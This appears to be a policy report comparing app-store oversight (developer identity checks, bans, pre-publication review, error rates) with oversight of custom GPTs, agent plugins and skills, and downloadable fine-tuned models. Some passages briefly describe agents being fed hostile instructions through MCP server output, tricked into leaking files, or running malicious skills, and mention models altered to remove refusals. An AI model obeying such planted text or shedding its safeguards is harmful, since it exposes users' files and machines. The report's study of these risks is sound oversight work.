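# What mobile app stores teach about overseeing AI agents and fine-tuned models

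## How app stores and AI platforms are built, and who controls what

A mobile app store is an online catalogue through which the maker of a phone's operating system distributes software that other people wrote. Apple opened its App Store in 2008, and Google runs the equivalent for Android phones, Google Play. Both companies require developers to identify themselves and check each app before listing it (pre-publication review). Once a user installs an app, the phone enforces a sandbox, which limits the files, network addresses and programs the app can reach. The app must also obtain permissions, which are rights to do specific things, such as read contacts. After publication, the stores watch for abuse and take apps down.

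AI companies now occupy a similar position. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which others build products, called downstream applications. The company that develops the model, the model provider, usually runs it and lets developers' software send it requests through an interface called an API. Some downstream applications are chatbots set up for one purpose. Others are AI agents, in which the model takes actions in other systems on a user's behalf, such as sending mail or editing files. Still others are fine-tuned models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) someone has changed by further training on new data.

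Whether app stores' methods carry over to AI agents and fine-tuned models depends largely on how much control the AI company has over them. Apple can require review because iPhones ordinarily won't run software that Apple hasn't approved. An AI company may have that kind of power over some applications built on its models but not others.

### The life of a mobile app

Suppose a small firm writes a budgeting app for the iPhone. It first joins Apple's developer programme. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, Apple verifies the real-world identity of the person or business, then issues a cryptographic certificate that the developer uses to sign the app. The signature links the code to a known developer and makes later tampering detectable.

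The firm then submits the app with a privacy policy, a working demo account for the reviewer and a written reason for each kind of sensitive data the app requests. According to Apple's *App Review*, Apple reviews every new app and update. If the reviewers refuse the app, they name the guideline it breaks, and the firm can write back, fix the fault and resubmit, or appeal to a review board. Up to this point, only the store and the developer can intervene.

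Once Apple has approved the app and the firm has released it, users can find it and governments can demand that Apple remove it. In 2025 Apple removed 2,045 apps after government demands, 1,213 of them in Russia, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Each removal applied only in the territory of the government that demanded it.

The operating system takes over from the store at installation. It requires a valid signature on all executable code and helps prevent an app from later loading unsigned code or rewriting itself, so the program that runs should be the one Apple reviewed. The user decides whether to install the app, which permissions to grant and when to delete it. A business can give in-house apps to its own employees without going through the store, although the phone must still get confirmation from Apple the first time such an app runs. In the European Union,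 developers can also distribute apps through other marketplaces after a more limited check that Apple calls notarization.

Updates also go through review, and iPhones then install them automatically unless the user has changed the setting. Apple counted an average of 46.6 billion automatic updates and 930 million downloads a week in 2025, or about fifty updates for every download. Most code therefore reaches phones without anyone choosing it at the time, so checking updates matters at least as much as the first review.

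An app can be removed in several ways. The developer can withdraw it, the user can delete it, or the store can delist it, which stops new downloads but may leave installed copies in place. Remote disabling stops or deletes the copies already in use. This requires control over the device, which Apple and Google have because each runs both a store and an operating system.

### Chatbots that run on the provider's servers

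A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a third party has configured. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, the builder writes instructions, uploads reference files, switches on capabilities such as web search and may connect outside services. None of this requires programming. *GPTRACKER*, a study of misuse in OpenAI's GPT Store by Shen, Shen and colleagues, traces what happens when a user asks a custom GPT about the weather. First, a system message loads the builder's configuration. The model then interprets the question and calls an outside weather service. The service returns structured data, which the model rewrites as a sentence.

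A custom GPT runs on OpenAI's machines, except for any calls to outside services, and users install nothing. OpenAI therefore has more control over a custom GPT than Apple has over an app, because it can cut off every user at once by shutting the GPT down. But OpenAI says it does not audit or control how outside services use or store data. The builder can edit the GPT but cannot read users' conversations with it. Outside researchers cannot read the GPT's instructions, because the GPT Store returns that field empty to everyone except the builder.

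Administrators of business and university accounts add another layer of control. They can block third-party GPTs altogether or allow only those they have approved, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*.

A GPT changes when its builder edits the instructions or when OpenAI changes the underlying model. When OpenAI retires a model, it moves the GPTs that used it to a similar current one. App developers face something comparable when Apple releases a new version of its operating system, but a GPT relies on the model for most of what it does. OpenAI can also discontinue GPTs altogether, and is doing so. Personal accounts can no longer create them, and the standard retirement date for the affected Enterprise customers is 11 December 2026, with plugins as the replacement.

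In an API application, the developer uses the same model but writes the software, finds the customers and runs everything except the model. A tutoring website, for instance, might send each pupil's question to OpenAI. Such an application may have no store listing to remove, but the provider can cut off the developer's access to the model or withdraw the model from everyone. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. If the tutoring firm also sells an iPhone app, it answers to both Apple and OpenAI. Apple reviews the app and OpenAI receives the requests to the model, but neither company sees the whole product.

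### Agents that load plugins and skills

An agent becomes more useful when outsiders can add to what it can do. An MCP server is a program, often run by a third party, that offers tools to an agent through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. An agent skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a new kind of task. A plugin is a listed add-on that contains an MCP server, skills or both.

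OpenAI has quickly changed the formats it offers outside developers, while Apple's developers have had one store throughout. OpenAI launched a first generation of plugins in March 2023 and shut it down in April 2024 in favour of custom GPTs, according to a software vendor's chronology, *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*. It then opened a directory of reviewed "apps" to outside developers, announced in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). A plugin directory has since taken over that role.

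OpenAI's current procedure looks much like Apple's. Under OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, a developer verifies an identity, uploads the package and waits for automated scans of its skills and tools. A developer with an MCP server must also prove control of the server's web domain and supply a test account, a video and eight test cases, three of which show the plugin declining to act. If OpenAI's review team approves the plugin, the developer chooses when to publish it. After publication, OpenAI scans the MCP server daily.

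Unlike a phone app, an MCP server runs on the developer's own machines. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, OpenAI keeps each tool's definition (its name, description and accepted inputs) but no copy of the code behind it. If a developer changes a tool's definition, the old one stays in force until the new one passes automated checks. But a change to what the tool does when an agent calls it takes effect at once, and the rules require no new submission as long as the published definition is still accurate. Mobile apps have a milder form of this gap, since many of them depend on servers that Apple never inspects. But those servers send data to code that Apple has reviewed, whereas an MCP server sends text to a model, which may treat it as an instruction.

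Stopping a listed plugin is comparatively easy. OpenAI reserves the right to remove one at any time without notice, and users can immediately end a service's access by disconnecting it. But the decision applies only to one company's products. OpenAI tells developers that listings and approvals in the marketplace of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, do not transfer to OpenAI's directory.

Many skills never pass through a company's directory. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, studied two community registries that build their lists by crawling public code repositories, with no central vetting. Skills from such registries run on the user's own computer, typically with all the user's privileges. Liu and colleagues found one that was presented as a calculator but whose script gave an outsider control of the machine. The model provider may still run the model that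 reads the skill's instructions, but it doesn't control the registry where the user found the skill or the computer that runs the script.

### Fine-tuned models offered for download

Anyone can download, copy and run the weights of an open-weight model. A hobbyist or company can train the model further on new data and upload the result to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai that hosts users' models. Other people can then download it and run it on their own hardware or rented servers.

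The original developer receives no requests, cannot push an update and cannot switch anything off. The hub can set rules and delist a model, but downloaded copies keep working and anyone who has one can upload it elsewhere. The phone's signature check doesn't help much either, because it applies to executable code, and weights are data that another program loads.

Many users want AI models with fewer restrictions. Four of the thirty models on the first page of the trending list in Hugging Face's *Models* had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. These labels refer to versions that someone has modified to remove the tendency to refuse requests. Two of the four had download counts of 2.18 million and 1.73 million.

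| Product | Who controls the model | Who controls the code | Who controls distribution | Who controls the machine it runs on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile app (iPhone) | Usually no foundation model | Developer, within what Apple signs and reviews | Apple | User, within limits that Apple's operating system sets |
| Custom GPT | Provider | Builder for the instructions, provider for the rest, third parties for outside services | Provider | Provider |
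| API application | Provider | Developer | Developer, or an app store | Provider for the model, developer and user for the rest |
| Agent with a listed plugin | Usually the agent's provider | Plugin developer, who can change server code at any time | Provider's directory | Plugin developer for the MCP server, provider or user for the agent |
| Agent with a skill from a community registry | Usually the agent's provider | Skill's author, then the user who holds a copy | Public repositories and the registries that index them | User |
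| Downloaded fine-tuned model | Anyone with a copy | Whoever runs it | Hub at first, then anyone with a copy | Whoever runs it |

### How many products there are

Apple counted 2,172,472 apps on its store in its 2025 report. The figures for custom GPTs are older and rougher. Users created more than three million in the first two months after the November 2023 launch, but many never became public. The GPT Store displayed only about 200 on its front page, so Shen and colleagues searched it for each of the 10,000 most common English words, repeated the search every two weeks, and had collected 755,297 GPTs by 23 October 2024. That total includes GPTs that had since disappeared and omits any that no search returned. It is also now historical, because the format is being phased out.

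The number of skills grew faster. Skills first appeared in October 2025 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By January 2026, Liu and colleagues had collected 98,380 of them from the two registries, excluding private repositories and the companies' own collections.

Model hubs have the largest number of listings. Hugging Face's live counter showed 3,192,960 models at the time of the trending list described above. The hub had started 2026 with 2.43 million and reached 2.96 million by the end of July, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's summer report. Much of the growth comes from variations on existing models. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), which covers the fall edition of the hub's report.

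These totals count different things. An entry on Apple's store is a product that passed a review, while an entry on Hugging Face may be a new model, a fine-tuned version or an existing model that someone converted into a smaller file. Use is also very uneven. In the summer figures that 华尔街见闻 relayed, 85.6 percent of models had fewer than 200 downloads in total, and 1.5 percent accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads. A hub could cover nearly all downloads by examining only that 1.5 percent, some 44,000 models, though a rarely downloaded model can still do serious harm if someone misuses it.

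### Four measures of whether a mechanism works

Stores often publish the number of bad apps they have blocked, but this number is a poor guide to success. If a store blocks B harmful submissions and misses M, the share it stops, the first measure, is B / (B + M). The store knows B, at least roughly, but not M, because it would have blocked any submission it recognised as harmful. Suppose two stores each block 900 harmful apps in a year, but one received 1,000 and the other received 10,000. The first stopped 90 percent and the second 9 percent, though both can report the same number blocked. B also rises when attackers try more often, or when a store counts each resubmission of the same app separately.

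Removal counts are similarly limited as a measure of protection from harm. Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025, and it attributes 72,271 of those removals to a continuing clean-up of outdated apps.

To learn about M, someone has to search the products that got through. Liu and colleagues did something similar with 98,380 skills that no store had filtered beforehand. They used pattern matching, with help from a language model, to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills. They ran these in isolated test environments baited with fake passwords, reviewed by hand the 762 that behaved oddly, and confirmed 157 as malicious. That is 0.16 percent of the total, which is a minimum because they classed the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern only as "likely benign".

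Checking a random sample of the unflagged skills would reduce the uncertainty, but the sample would have to be large. If reviewers checked 1,000 and found none malicious, they could say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 0.3 percent of the unflagged skills were malicious, using a standard statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size). In a pool of 94,093, that could still mean about 280 malicious skills, more than the number confirmed.

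The second measure is the share of installs that are of harmful products, or the share of uses where nobody installs anything. It weights each product by the number of people it reaches, so one malicious app with a million users counts for more than a thousand that nobody opened. Because downloads are so concentrated, this share can differ enormously from the share among listings. The 157 skills are a count of listings, so they do not show how many computers ran one.

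The third measure is time until removal, which depends on the date you count from. Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 rule-breaking GPTs to OpenAI on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 of them (73 percent) were gone by 25 September. Those two weeks are counted from the report, but the delay that matters to users starts at publication, and some of the GPTs may have been public for months before anyone reported them.

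The last measure is the burden on honest developers. It is needed because a store could score perfectly on the other three measures by rejecting everything. The burden includes waiting, paperwork, wrongful rejections and products that people never build because the rules put them off. The available figures are hard to interpret. In 2025 Apple approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected, but that total includes submissions from both developers who fixed a real fault and developers who had done nothing wrong. Developers appealed 26,305 app removals that year, and Apple restored 423 apps, about 1.6 percent. Apple says this is because most of the appealed removals involved fraud or illegality, but the rate could also be low if reviewers seldom reverse a colleague's decision.

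## Identifying developers and banning repeat offenders

Removing a harmful app achieves little if its developer can open a new account and submit it again. Apple and Google ask developers who they are before listing their apps, so they can ban a person or company as well as an account.

### What developers must supply

An individual who joins Apple's developer programme must be at least 18 and pay 99 US dollars a year, according to Apple's *Choosing a Membership*. Apple also asks for a legal name, phone number and address, and it refuses aliases and P.O. boxes. It sometimes asks for a government identification number or a picture of a photo ID, according to Apple's *Identity verification*. A company gives its legal name and a D-U-N-S number, a nine-digit identifier that the business-data firm Dun & Bradstreet issues for free. The store then lists that person or company as the app's seller,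 according to Apple's *Account Help*.

Google Play charges a $25 registration fee and collects similar details, listed in *Required information to create a Play Console developer account*. Google sends one-time passwords to check that phone numbers and email addresses work. Developers who earn money through its billing system must also verify a bank account, for example by reporting the exact amount of a small deposit from Google. A company without a D-U-N-S number may wait up to 30 days for one.

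Google requires developers who opened a personal account after 13 November 2023 to run a closed test with at least 12 people for 14 days in a row before applying for public release.

Google publicly displays an individual developer's legal name, country and email address, and adds the full address if the developer makes money on Play. In the European Union, Article 30 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform where consumers buy from traders to collect each trader's contact details, proof of identity, payment account and any trade-register number. The platform must make its best efforts to check this information and must show buyers the contact details. A trader is anyone selling in the course of business, so a hobbyist who gives an app away usually falls outside the rule. In February 2025 Apple began removing apps from its EU stores if their developers had not declared whether they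 were traders. Unlike a store's ban, the EU rule is meant to let a customer find the seller and make a claim.

### Making a ban last

When Google terminates a developer's account, it removes all the developer's apps, and the developer loses their users and ratings. Google also closes related accounts and any new account the developer opens, without refunding the fee. The developer gets one appeal per termination.

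To enforce a ban, Google has to recognise the developer if they return. Names, phone numbers and bank details can help, but none is enough on its own. Google also lets a company open several accounts under one D-U-N-S number, so closing one account doesn't exclude the company unless Google identifies its other accounts.

A banned developer has to register again after every ban, whereas an honest one registers only once. How much this deters offenders depends on how much an account earns before the store closes it. If a fraudulent app makes $100 a day and survives for ten days, it earns $1,000, so a fee of $25 or $99 hardly matters. The 14-day test matters more because it stretches each cycle from 10 days to 24, which cuts the offender's average income to about $42 a day unless they prepare several accounts at once. A new identity that the store hasn't banned is harder to get than the money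 or time, so the strength of the deterrent depends on how hard it is to obtain one.

Connecting accounts can also punish the wrong people. The studio Raya Games lost its Play account and all its apps, and Google's notice referred to violations by "associated accounts". *Google terminated a company's Play Store account* gives the studio's own reconstruction, which traces the problem to a former employee whose personal account Google had terminated in December 2021, more than two years after almost all ties between them had ended.

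### What the ban counts show

In 2025 Apple terminated 193,035 developer accounts, 192,702 for fraud and 333 for export-control violations. It also rejected more than 138,000 enrolments and admitted over 306,000 new developers, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). For every three developers it admitted, Apple terminated almost two accounts for fraud. Some of the terminated accounts were probably years old, but Apple evidently still has to catch a lot of fraud after enrolment.

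More than half of the accounts Apple terminated for fraud, at least 102,000, had no app removed for fraud that year. Apple removed 90,608 apps under the fraud clause, and each app belongs to one account. Apple may have caught many of these accounts before they published anything, which would be the best outcome for users, but its figures don't show whether it did.

Developers appealed 10,127 terminations and Apple restored 499 accounts, or 4.9 percent. That is three times the success rate of appeals against app removals. Apple again says that most of the appealed cases involved fraud. But mobilegamer.biz's *App Store fraud crackdown wrongly nukes accounts and withholds millions from devs* reports that Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's App Review team, says several developers told him Apple had accused them of fraud without evidence and kept their earnings. According to *Digital Will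 Sues Apple Over Developer Account Termination*, Digital Will got its account back without explanation about five months after losing its apps and two months after sending Apple a lawyer's letter. Developers who don't know what they are accused of can hardly rebut it, so a failed appeal is weak evidence that the ban was right.

Google's counts have fallen while Apple's have risen:

| Year | Developer accounts Apple terminated | Developer accounts Google banned |
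|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 118,000 | 333,000 |
| 2024 | 146,000 | 158,000 |
| 2025 | 193,035 | Over 80,000 |

Google says its protections are discouraging offenders, and credits developer verification, compulsory checks before review and the testing requirement. The timing is consistent with this, since the testing requirement was introduced just before bans first fell. But Google would also ban fewer accounts if it turned more people away at registration, missed more offenders, or if each offender opened fewer accounts. Some offenders may also have left Play for other channels. Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Play in 2025, although a better scanner would also find more.

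Apple gave a similar explanation when its count fell from 428,000 in 2022 to 118,000 in 2023, saying it had become better at preventing fraudulent accounts. The count rose in 2024, and the blog post *Apple Gets Its Annual Fraud Prevention Headlines* asks whether the increase reflected weaker controls at sign-up or more attempts at fraud, and whether anyone could know. It would be more useful to know what share of banned developers come back and how long they last before the next ban. Neither company includes either measure in its annual figures.

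### Extending verification beyond Google Play

Android users can also install apps from other stores or directly from websites (sideloading), so a ban from Google Play doesn't stop a developer from distributing apps there. Google is now closing this gap by requiring developers to verify their identity and register their apps wherever they distribute them. A developer who works only outside Play pays $25, supplies a government identity document and shows that they hold the cryptographic key that signs each app. Companies also need a D-U-N-S number and an official company document, according to Google's *Verify your Android developer identity information*.

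Google can enforce this because it controls software on the phones themselves. The rule covers certified devices, which come with Google's services. F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, says these make up more than 95 percent of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

Google began enforcing developer verification on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from participating stores (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). In January 2027 it will start extending enforcement worldwide, first to seven distributors and then, over several months, to every source of apps. Registered apps already account for over 99 percent of Android installs (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will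 reach every install source*). This is weak evidence that independent developers have accepted the scheme, because Google registers 99 percent of Play apps automatically (Google, *Android developer verification*).

Students and hobbyists can open a limited account without a fee or government ID. Google first capped these accounts at 20 devices and has since raised the cap to 50. Users can also install unregistered apps through what Google calls an advanced flow. They turn on a developer setting, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone, wait 24 hours and then return to give final approval (Simons, 2026, *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). The delay is there because scammers often talk victims through an installation on a live call.

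Opponents object to needing Google's approval at all. The campaign Keep Android Open argues that people bought Android phones believing they could run whatever they chose, and that developers should be able to share an app with friends without registering with Google. F-Droid raised a more practical problem in 2025, arguing that it could not force the volunteers whose apps it carries to register, and that registering the apps in its own name would take distribution rights away from them. Mehta (2026) reported in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* that F-Droid has kept up its opposition while preparing the update.

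Google replies in its *Frequently asked questions* that Android remains open, because developers can still use any store and people who have completed the advanced flow can still install unregistered apps. The campaign's claim in *Your phone is about to stop being yours* that there is "no opt-out" is therefore wrong. But the opt-out burdens small developers, since each of their users has to complete it. Unregistered apps that people already have also cannot update unless the advanced flow is on or the user installs the update with a developer tool, so some users could miss security fixes.

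Google's main evidence for the change is that it found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Play (Forsythe 2026, *Android developer verification*). This is a good reason to worry about sideloading in general, but it doesn't show that F-Droid is dangerous, because the figure combines careful stores with links in scam messages. It also doesn't show that identity checks will reduce the malware. Google announced the dates for worldwide enforcement only seven weeks after enforcement began in the first four countries, which left little time to measure the effect there.

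Google also says that when it verifies a developer, it collects nothing about what an app contains or does. That answers the fear that Google will review every sideloaded app, but not the objection about Google's power. Verification can keep offenders out only if Google can refuse to register them, and Google could also refuse a developer it had banned by mistake.

### Identity checks on AI platforms

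OpenAI checks the identity of plugin publishers and any business they represent. *Plugin guidelines* requires publishers to confirm their affiliation with that business and give users a working support contact. Knowing the publisher is especially useful when a plugin relies on an MCP server, because the developer can change what the server does without a new review. A developer with a business to protect has more to lose from abusing that ability than an anonymous one.

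In 2025, OpenAI introduced organisation verification for API customers, which required a government ID for access to some of its most advanced models. One ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it slower for a banned customer to start again under the same ID. However, the check covers only the business that buys access. If a verified tutoring company serves ten thousand pupils, OpenAI doesn't know who they are and relies on the company to stop any of them misusing the product.

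Model hubs and community skill registries require much less proof of identity than app stores do. An email address is enough to open a Hugging Face account, and the two registries that Liu and colleagues studied took skills directly from public code repositories. A banned uploader can return almost immediately. Stronger identity checks could help against prolific offenders, since one actor made 54.1 percent of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed.

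A hub that wanted such checks could borrow Google's limited accounts, letting anonymous users share models on a small scale and asking for identification once downloads pass a threshold. Because a few models get most of the downloads, most hobbyists would never reach the threshold. But a hub has no equivalent of the certified phone, so an uploader it turns away can use another site.

Identifying a developer also doesn't establish whether its product is acceptable. Apple removed two apps by Ex-Human, an AI company that had been accused of enabling sexualised chats with underage characters, but both apps were still on Google Play when the company sued Apple, according to AppleInsider's *AI startup suing Apple over alleged arbitrary enforcement of App Store rules*. And a plugin publisher who is honest, verified and easy to reach can still release a tool that an outsider can trick into leaking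 a user's files.

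## Reviewing mobile apps before publication

Apple and Google examine apps as well as their developers. Software screens submissions, and human reviewers judge what it can't. This stops many broken and copied apps, but a reviewer typically has only minutes for each app and can judge it only by how it behaves during the test.

### From submission to decision

Apple starts with automated analysis. Static analysis examines an app's code without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the app and records what it does. An Apple tool called Mercury does both, according to MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021), which draws on documents from a court case. Mercury searches for hidden code and records data such as battery use, file access and requests to use the phone's hardware. 9to5Mac reported from the same case that Apple also checks whether an app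 uses operating system functions that Apple reserves for itself, and whether it closely resembles an app already on the store.

A person then tries the app on Apple devices. The reviewer compares it with its description and considers whether its permission requests make sense, according to the judgment in *Epic v. Apple* (2021), a case Fortnite's maker brought against Apple's control of app distribution. The budgeting app from earlier could reasonably ask for camera access to scan receipts, but a reviewer should question a request for health data. Reviewers apply the App Review Guidelines, which Apple first published in 2010 and revises at least once a year.

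Apple employs its reviewers directly and pays them by the hour. They all start with iPhone apps and later train to review apps with subscriptions and other purchases, according to CNBC reporting that Tsai quotes in *Inside Apple's App Review Team*. In 2019 each reviewer had a quota of 50 to 100 apps a day and typically spent five or ten minutes on each, according to Cult of Mac's summary of the same reporting. An executive board decides the hardest cases.

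A developer who fixes the fault that led to a rejection and resubmits the app may then be told about a different one. In *The App Store Review Process Is Operationally Broken*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer complains of never getting a complete review. Another replies that there is no such thing, because reviewers stop looking once they have a reason to reject. Stopping early saves reviewers time, but an app with three faults may need three rounds of fixes.

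Google tries to catch faults before developers submit an app. Its programming tool for Android warns them about rules on permissions and personal data as they write code. Its developer website then checks for common problems, such as a broken link to a privacy policy. Google says it runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, and in 2025 it added generative AI models to help its human reviewers find malicious patterns. Developers can correct a rejected app and submit it again, as they can at Apple.

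### What the stores rejected in 2025

Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244, or 23 percent. About 1.2 million of the rejected submissions were new apps and nearly 800,000 were updates. One submission can break several rules, so the reasons in this table add up to more than the number of rejections:

| Section of Apple's guidelines | Typical problems | Rejections citing it | Per 100 rejected submissions |
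|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Crashes, unfinished features, inaccurate descriptions | 1,354,418 | 65 |
| Legal | Privacy, intellectual property | 495,673 | 24 |
| Design | Copycats, spam, apps that do too little | 415,532 | 20 |
| Business | Payments and subscriptions | 283,820 | 14 |
| Safety | Offensive or dangerous content | 151,159 | 7 |
| Other | | 4,145 | Under 1 |

Most rejections therefore concern quality at least partly, so the total of two million overstates the number of attempts to harm users. But the Safety row undercounts harmful apps, because Apple files many of them under other headings. Apple cited over 443,000 submissions for privacy violations. It rejected more than 371,000 for copying other apps, spamming or misleading users, and over 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features.

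Apple approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them, or 18 for every 100 rejections. The share of rejected apps that eventually reached the store could be higher, because an app that Apple rejects four times and then approves may count as four rejections and only one approval. Without a count of distinct apps, it is impossible to tell how many Apple kept out for good.

Apple rejects a smaller share of app submissions now than in 2019, when it rejected 36 percent of 4.8 million, according to 9to5Mac. Submissions have since risen by 89 percent and rejections by only 20 percent. Developers may be submitting better apps, or reviewers may be letting more bad ones through. As the judge in *Epic v. Apple* noted, a rejection rate does not measure how often reviewers make mistakes.

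Google prevented over 1.75 million apps that broke its policies from reaching Play in 2025, down from 2.36 million in 2024. Google credits deterrence for the drop, as it does for its falling number of bans. But its checks before submission would also reduce the count, since an app is never blocked if its developer fixes a bad permission request before submitting it. The count also can't be compared directly with Apple's, because Apple counts every rejected attempt, including apps rejected only because they crash.

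### What got through

The *Epic v. Apple* trial produced one of the few public estimates of how often Apple's reviewers make mistakes. Phillip Shoemaker, the former head of App Review, testified that the error rate was around 15 percent in 2015. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the process imperfect but the error rate relatively small.

An error rate of 15 percent may not be small, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which errors Shoemaker counted. Suppose 5 of every 100 submissions are harmful. Fifteen wrong decisions could mean that reviewers approved all five and rejected ten honest apps, or that they stopped all five and rejected fifteen honest apps. Users would be far safer in the second case, even though the error rate is the same. Apple may not have known which case was closer to the truth. Craig Federighi, its head of software, acknowledged at trial that Apple had tools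 for collecting malware data on Macs but not on iPhones.

Epic pointed to scams and school-shooting games that Apple had approved. The judge gave these examples little weight, because they couldn't show how many more such apps there would be without review. Epic also cited apps that it called pornographic, but they turned out to be dating apps with suggestive pictures.

In 2021 The Washington Post examined the 1,000 apps that earned the most on Apple's store on one day and judged 18 of them, or 1.8 percent, to be scams, according to MacRumors' *Study Finds Up to 2% of Top 1,000 Paid Apps* (2021). The market research firm Appfigures estimated that the scams had cost customers $48 million. Some apps displayed false warnings that a virus had infected the user's device, then sold software to deal with it. Another charged $4.99 a week to read QR codes, which the iPhone's own camera could already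 do, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Is Apple's App Store Teeming With Scams?*. Apple removed two thirds of the 18 after the Post identified them.

Because the Post started from a revenue ranking, the scams it found had passed review and were already reaching many paying customers. The 1.8 percent figure is not an estimate for the whole store, because apps that overcharge are more likely to appear in a revenue ranking than in a random sample, and apps that steal money outside Apple's payment system don't appear in it.

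A case from 2026 shows how much such a ranking can miss. CoinDesk linked a fake version of Ledger Live, an app for managing cryptocurrency, to thefts of at least $9.5 million, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Macworld: 'Use Apple's App Store at Your Own Risk'*. One victim lost 5.9 bitcoin after downloading it from Apple's store while setting up a new computer. In the same period, Apple removed the app Freecash only after the news site TechCrunch asked about it. Google Play still listed it that afternoon but has since removed it. In a newer count limited to face-swapping apps, researchers tested 155 from the two stores and found that 109 could make sexual deepfakes, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores*.

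None of this shows how much worse a store would be without review. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) came closer to an answer by comparing different sources of Android apps. The study used records from June to September 2019 for 12 million devices owned by a security company's customers. It classed an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus programs flagged it, so the category included both malware and nuisances such as aggressive advertising software.

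Google Play supplied 87 percent of all installs and 67 percent of unwanted ones. It was the largest source of unwanted apps because so many installs came from it, but it was also among the safest. Only 0.6 percent of the distinct app files that people installed from Play were unwanted, compared with 3.2 percent from other stores and 3.8 percent from web browsers. Some rivals, such as Amazon's store at 0.7 percent, did nearly as well as Play, but the rate for Huawei's store was 11.7 percent.

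The gap between Play and other stores is smaller when every install is counted, rather than every distinct file. Other stores supplied 5.7 percent of all installs but 10.4 percent of unwanted ones, about 1.8 times their share. Play supplied about 0.8 times its share. An install from another store was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Play, whereas a distinct file from another store was five times as likely.

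The difference suggests that Google's defences worked, but it doesn't isolate the effect of review, because Google also removes apps after publication and stores attract different developers. Kotzias and colleagues had antivirus reports for only 13 percent of the files and treated the rest as harmless, so the true amount of unwanted software was probably higher. Their sample also leaned towards North America, Europe and Japan. Google's more recent claim that sideloaded sources have over 90 times more malware than Play isn't directly comparable, because Kotzias and colleagues also counted nuisance software and analysed other stores separately from web downloads.

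### The surge of AI-written apps in 2026

AI coding tools now let people with little or no programming experience build an app by describing it. According to Sensor Tower data in TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* (2026), developers released almost 560,000 new apps on Apple's store in the first half of 2026, compared with around 600,000 in all of 2025. Downloads rose only 2 percent over the same six months (Mendes, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, 2026). Most of the additional apps probably reach few people, but reviewers have to examine them before anyone knows which will become popular.

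Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that it had handled an average of 378,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks (*App Store review times are being dragged down*, 2026). That is more than twice the 2025 average of about 175,000 and equivalent to 19.7 million a year. Apple said an average review took 1.5 days, or 14 hours for a minor update. To keep up, it had prioritized updates, automated more of the work and added safeguards against developers who resubmit an app without fixing it. In June it had also raised the standard for new apps (Burkhardt, *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*, 2026).

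Several game studios, by contrast, told Mobilegamer.biz that they were waiting weeks for approval. One had five apps that had waited more than a week at Apple, though Google had approved all five within 24 hours. Another said that reviewers had overlooked its test accounts and notes, and that some rejections seemed automated and mistaken. Developers in *What is happening with the Apple App Review process?*, a thread on Apple's own forum, also complained that reviewers had not read their notes.

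Both accounts can be true. If 95 percent of submissions took 0.8 days and the other 5 percent took 15 days, the average would be 1.5 days, but almost 19,000 of the 378,000 weekly submissions would have the longer wait, enough to produce many complaints. New apps may account for most of the long waits. Apple said that some new apps need extra scrutiny, and a mid-sized studio with a five-year-old game had noticed no change in how quickly Apple reviewed its updates. The studios that complained were anonymous and chose to come forward, so their complaints can't show how common long waits are.

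Apple's figures suggest review has slowed. In the Epic case, it claimed to complete 96 percent of reviews within 24 hours. By July 2026, it was saying it approved 90 percent of apps within 48 hours.

A longer wait hurts honest developers, but a hurried review could be worse for users. Shoemaker warned that the surge could strain Apple's resources and let malware through. It is unclear whether this has happened, because the public figures for 2026 cover volume and speed, not the harmful apps that reviewers missed.

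### How many minutes each submission gets

In 2024, the latest year with a count of Apple's reviewers, nearly 500 people handled over 130,000 submissions a week. *The Mythical App Store Reviewer Month* (2026), by the developer Jeff Johnson, uses these figures to estimate that each submission got less than ten minutes on average. If 500 people each work 40 hours a week, they have 1.2 million minutes between them, or about nine minutes per submission.

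Fortune's *40 staffers 2 reviews 8500 iphone apps per week* (2009) provides an early comparison, and the Epic case provides one for 2021. The rows for 2025 and 2026 assume that Apple still has 500 reviewers:

| Period | Reviewers | Submissions a week | Minutes available for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 40 | 8,500 | 11.3 |
| 2021 | 500 | 100,000 | 12 |
| 2024 | 500 | 130,000 | 9.2 |
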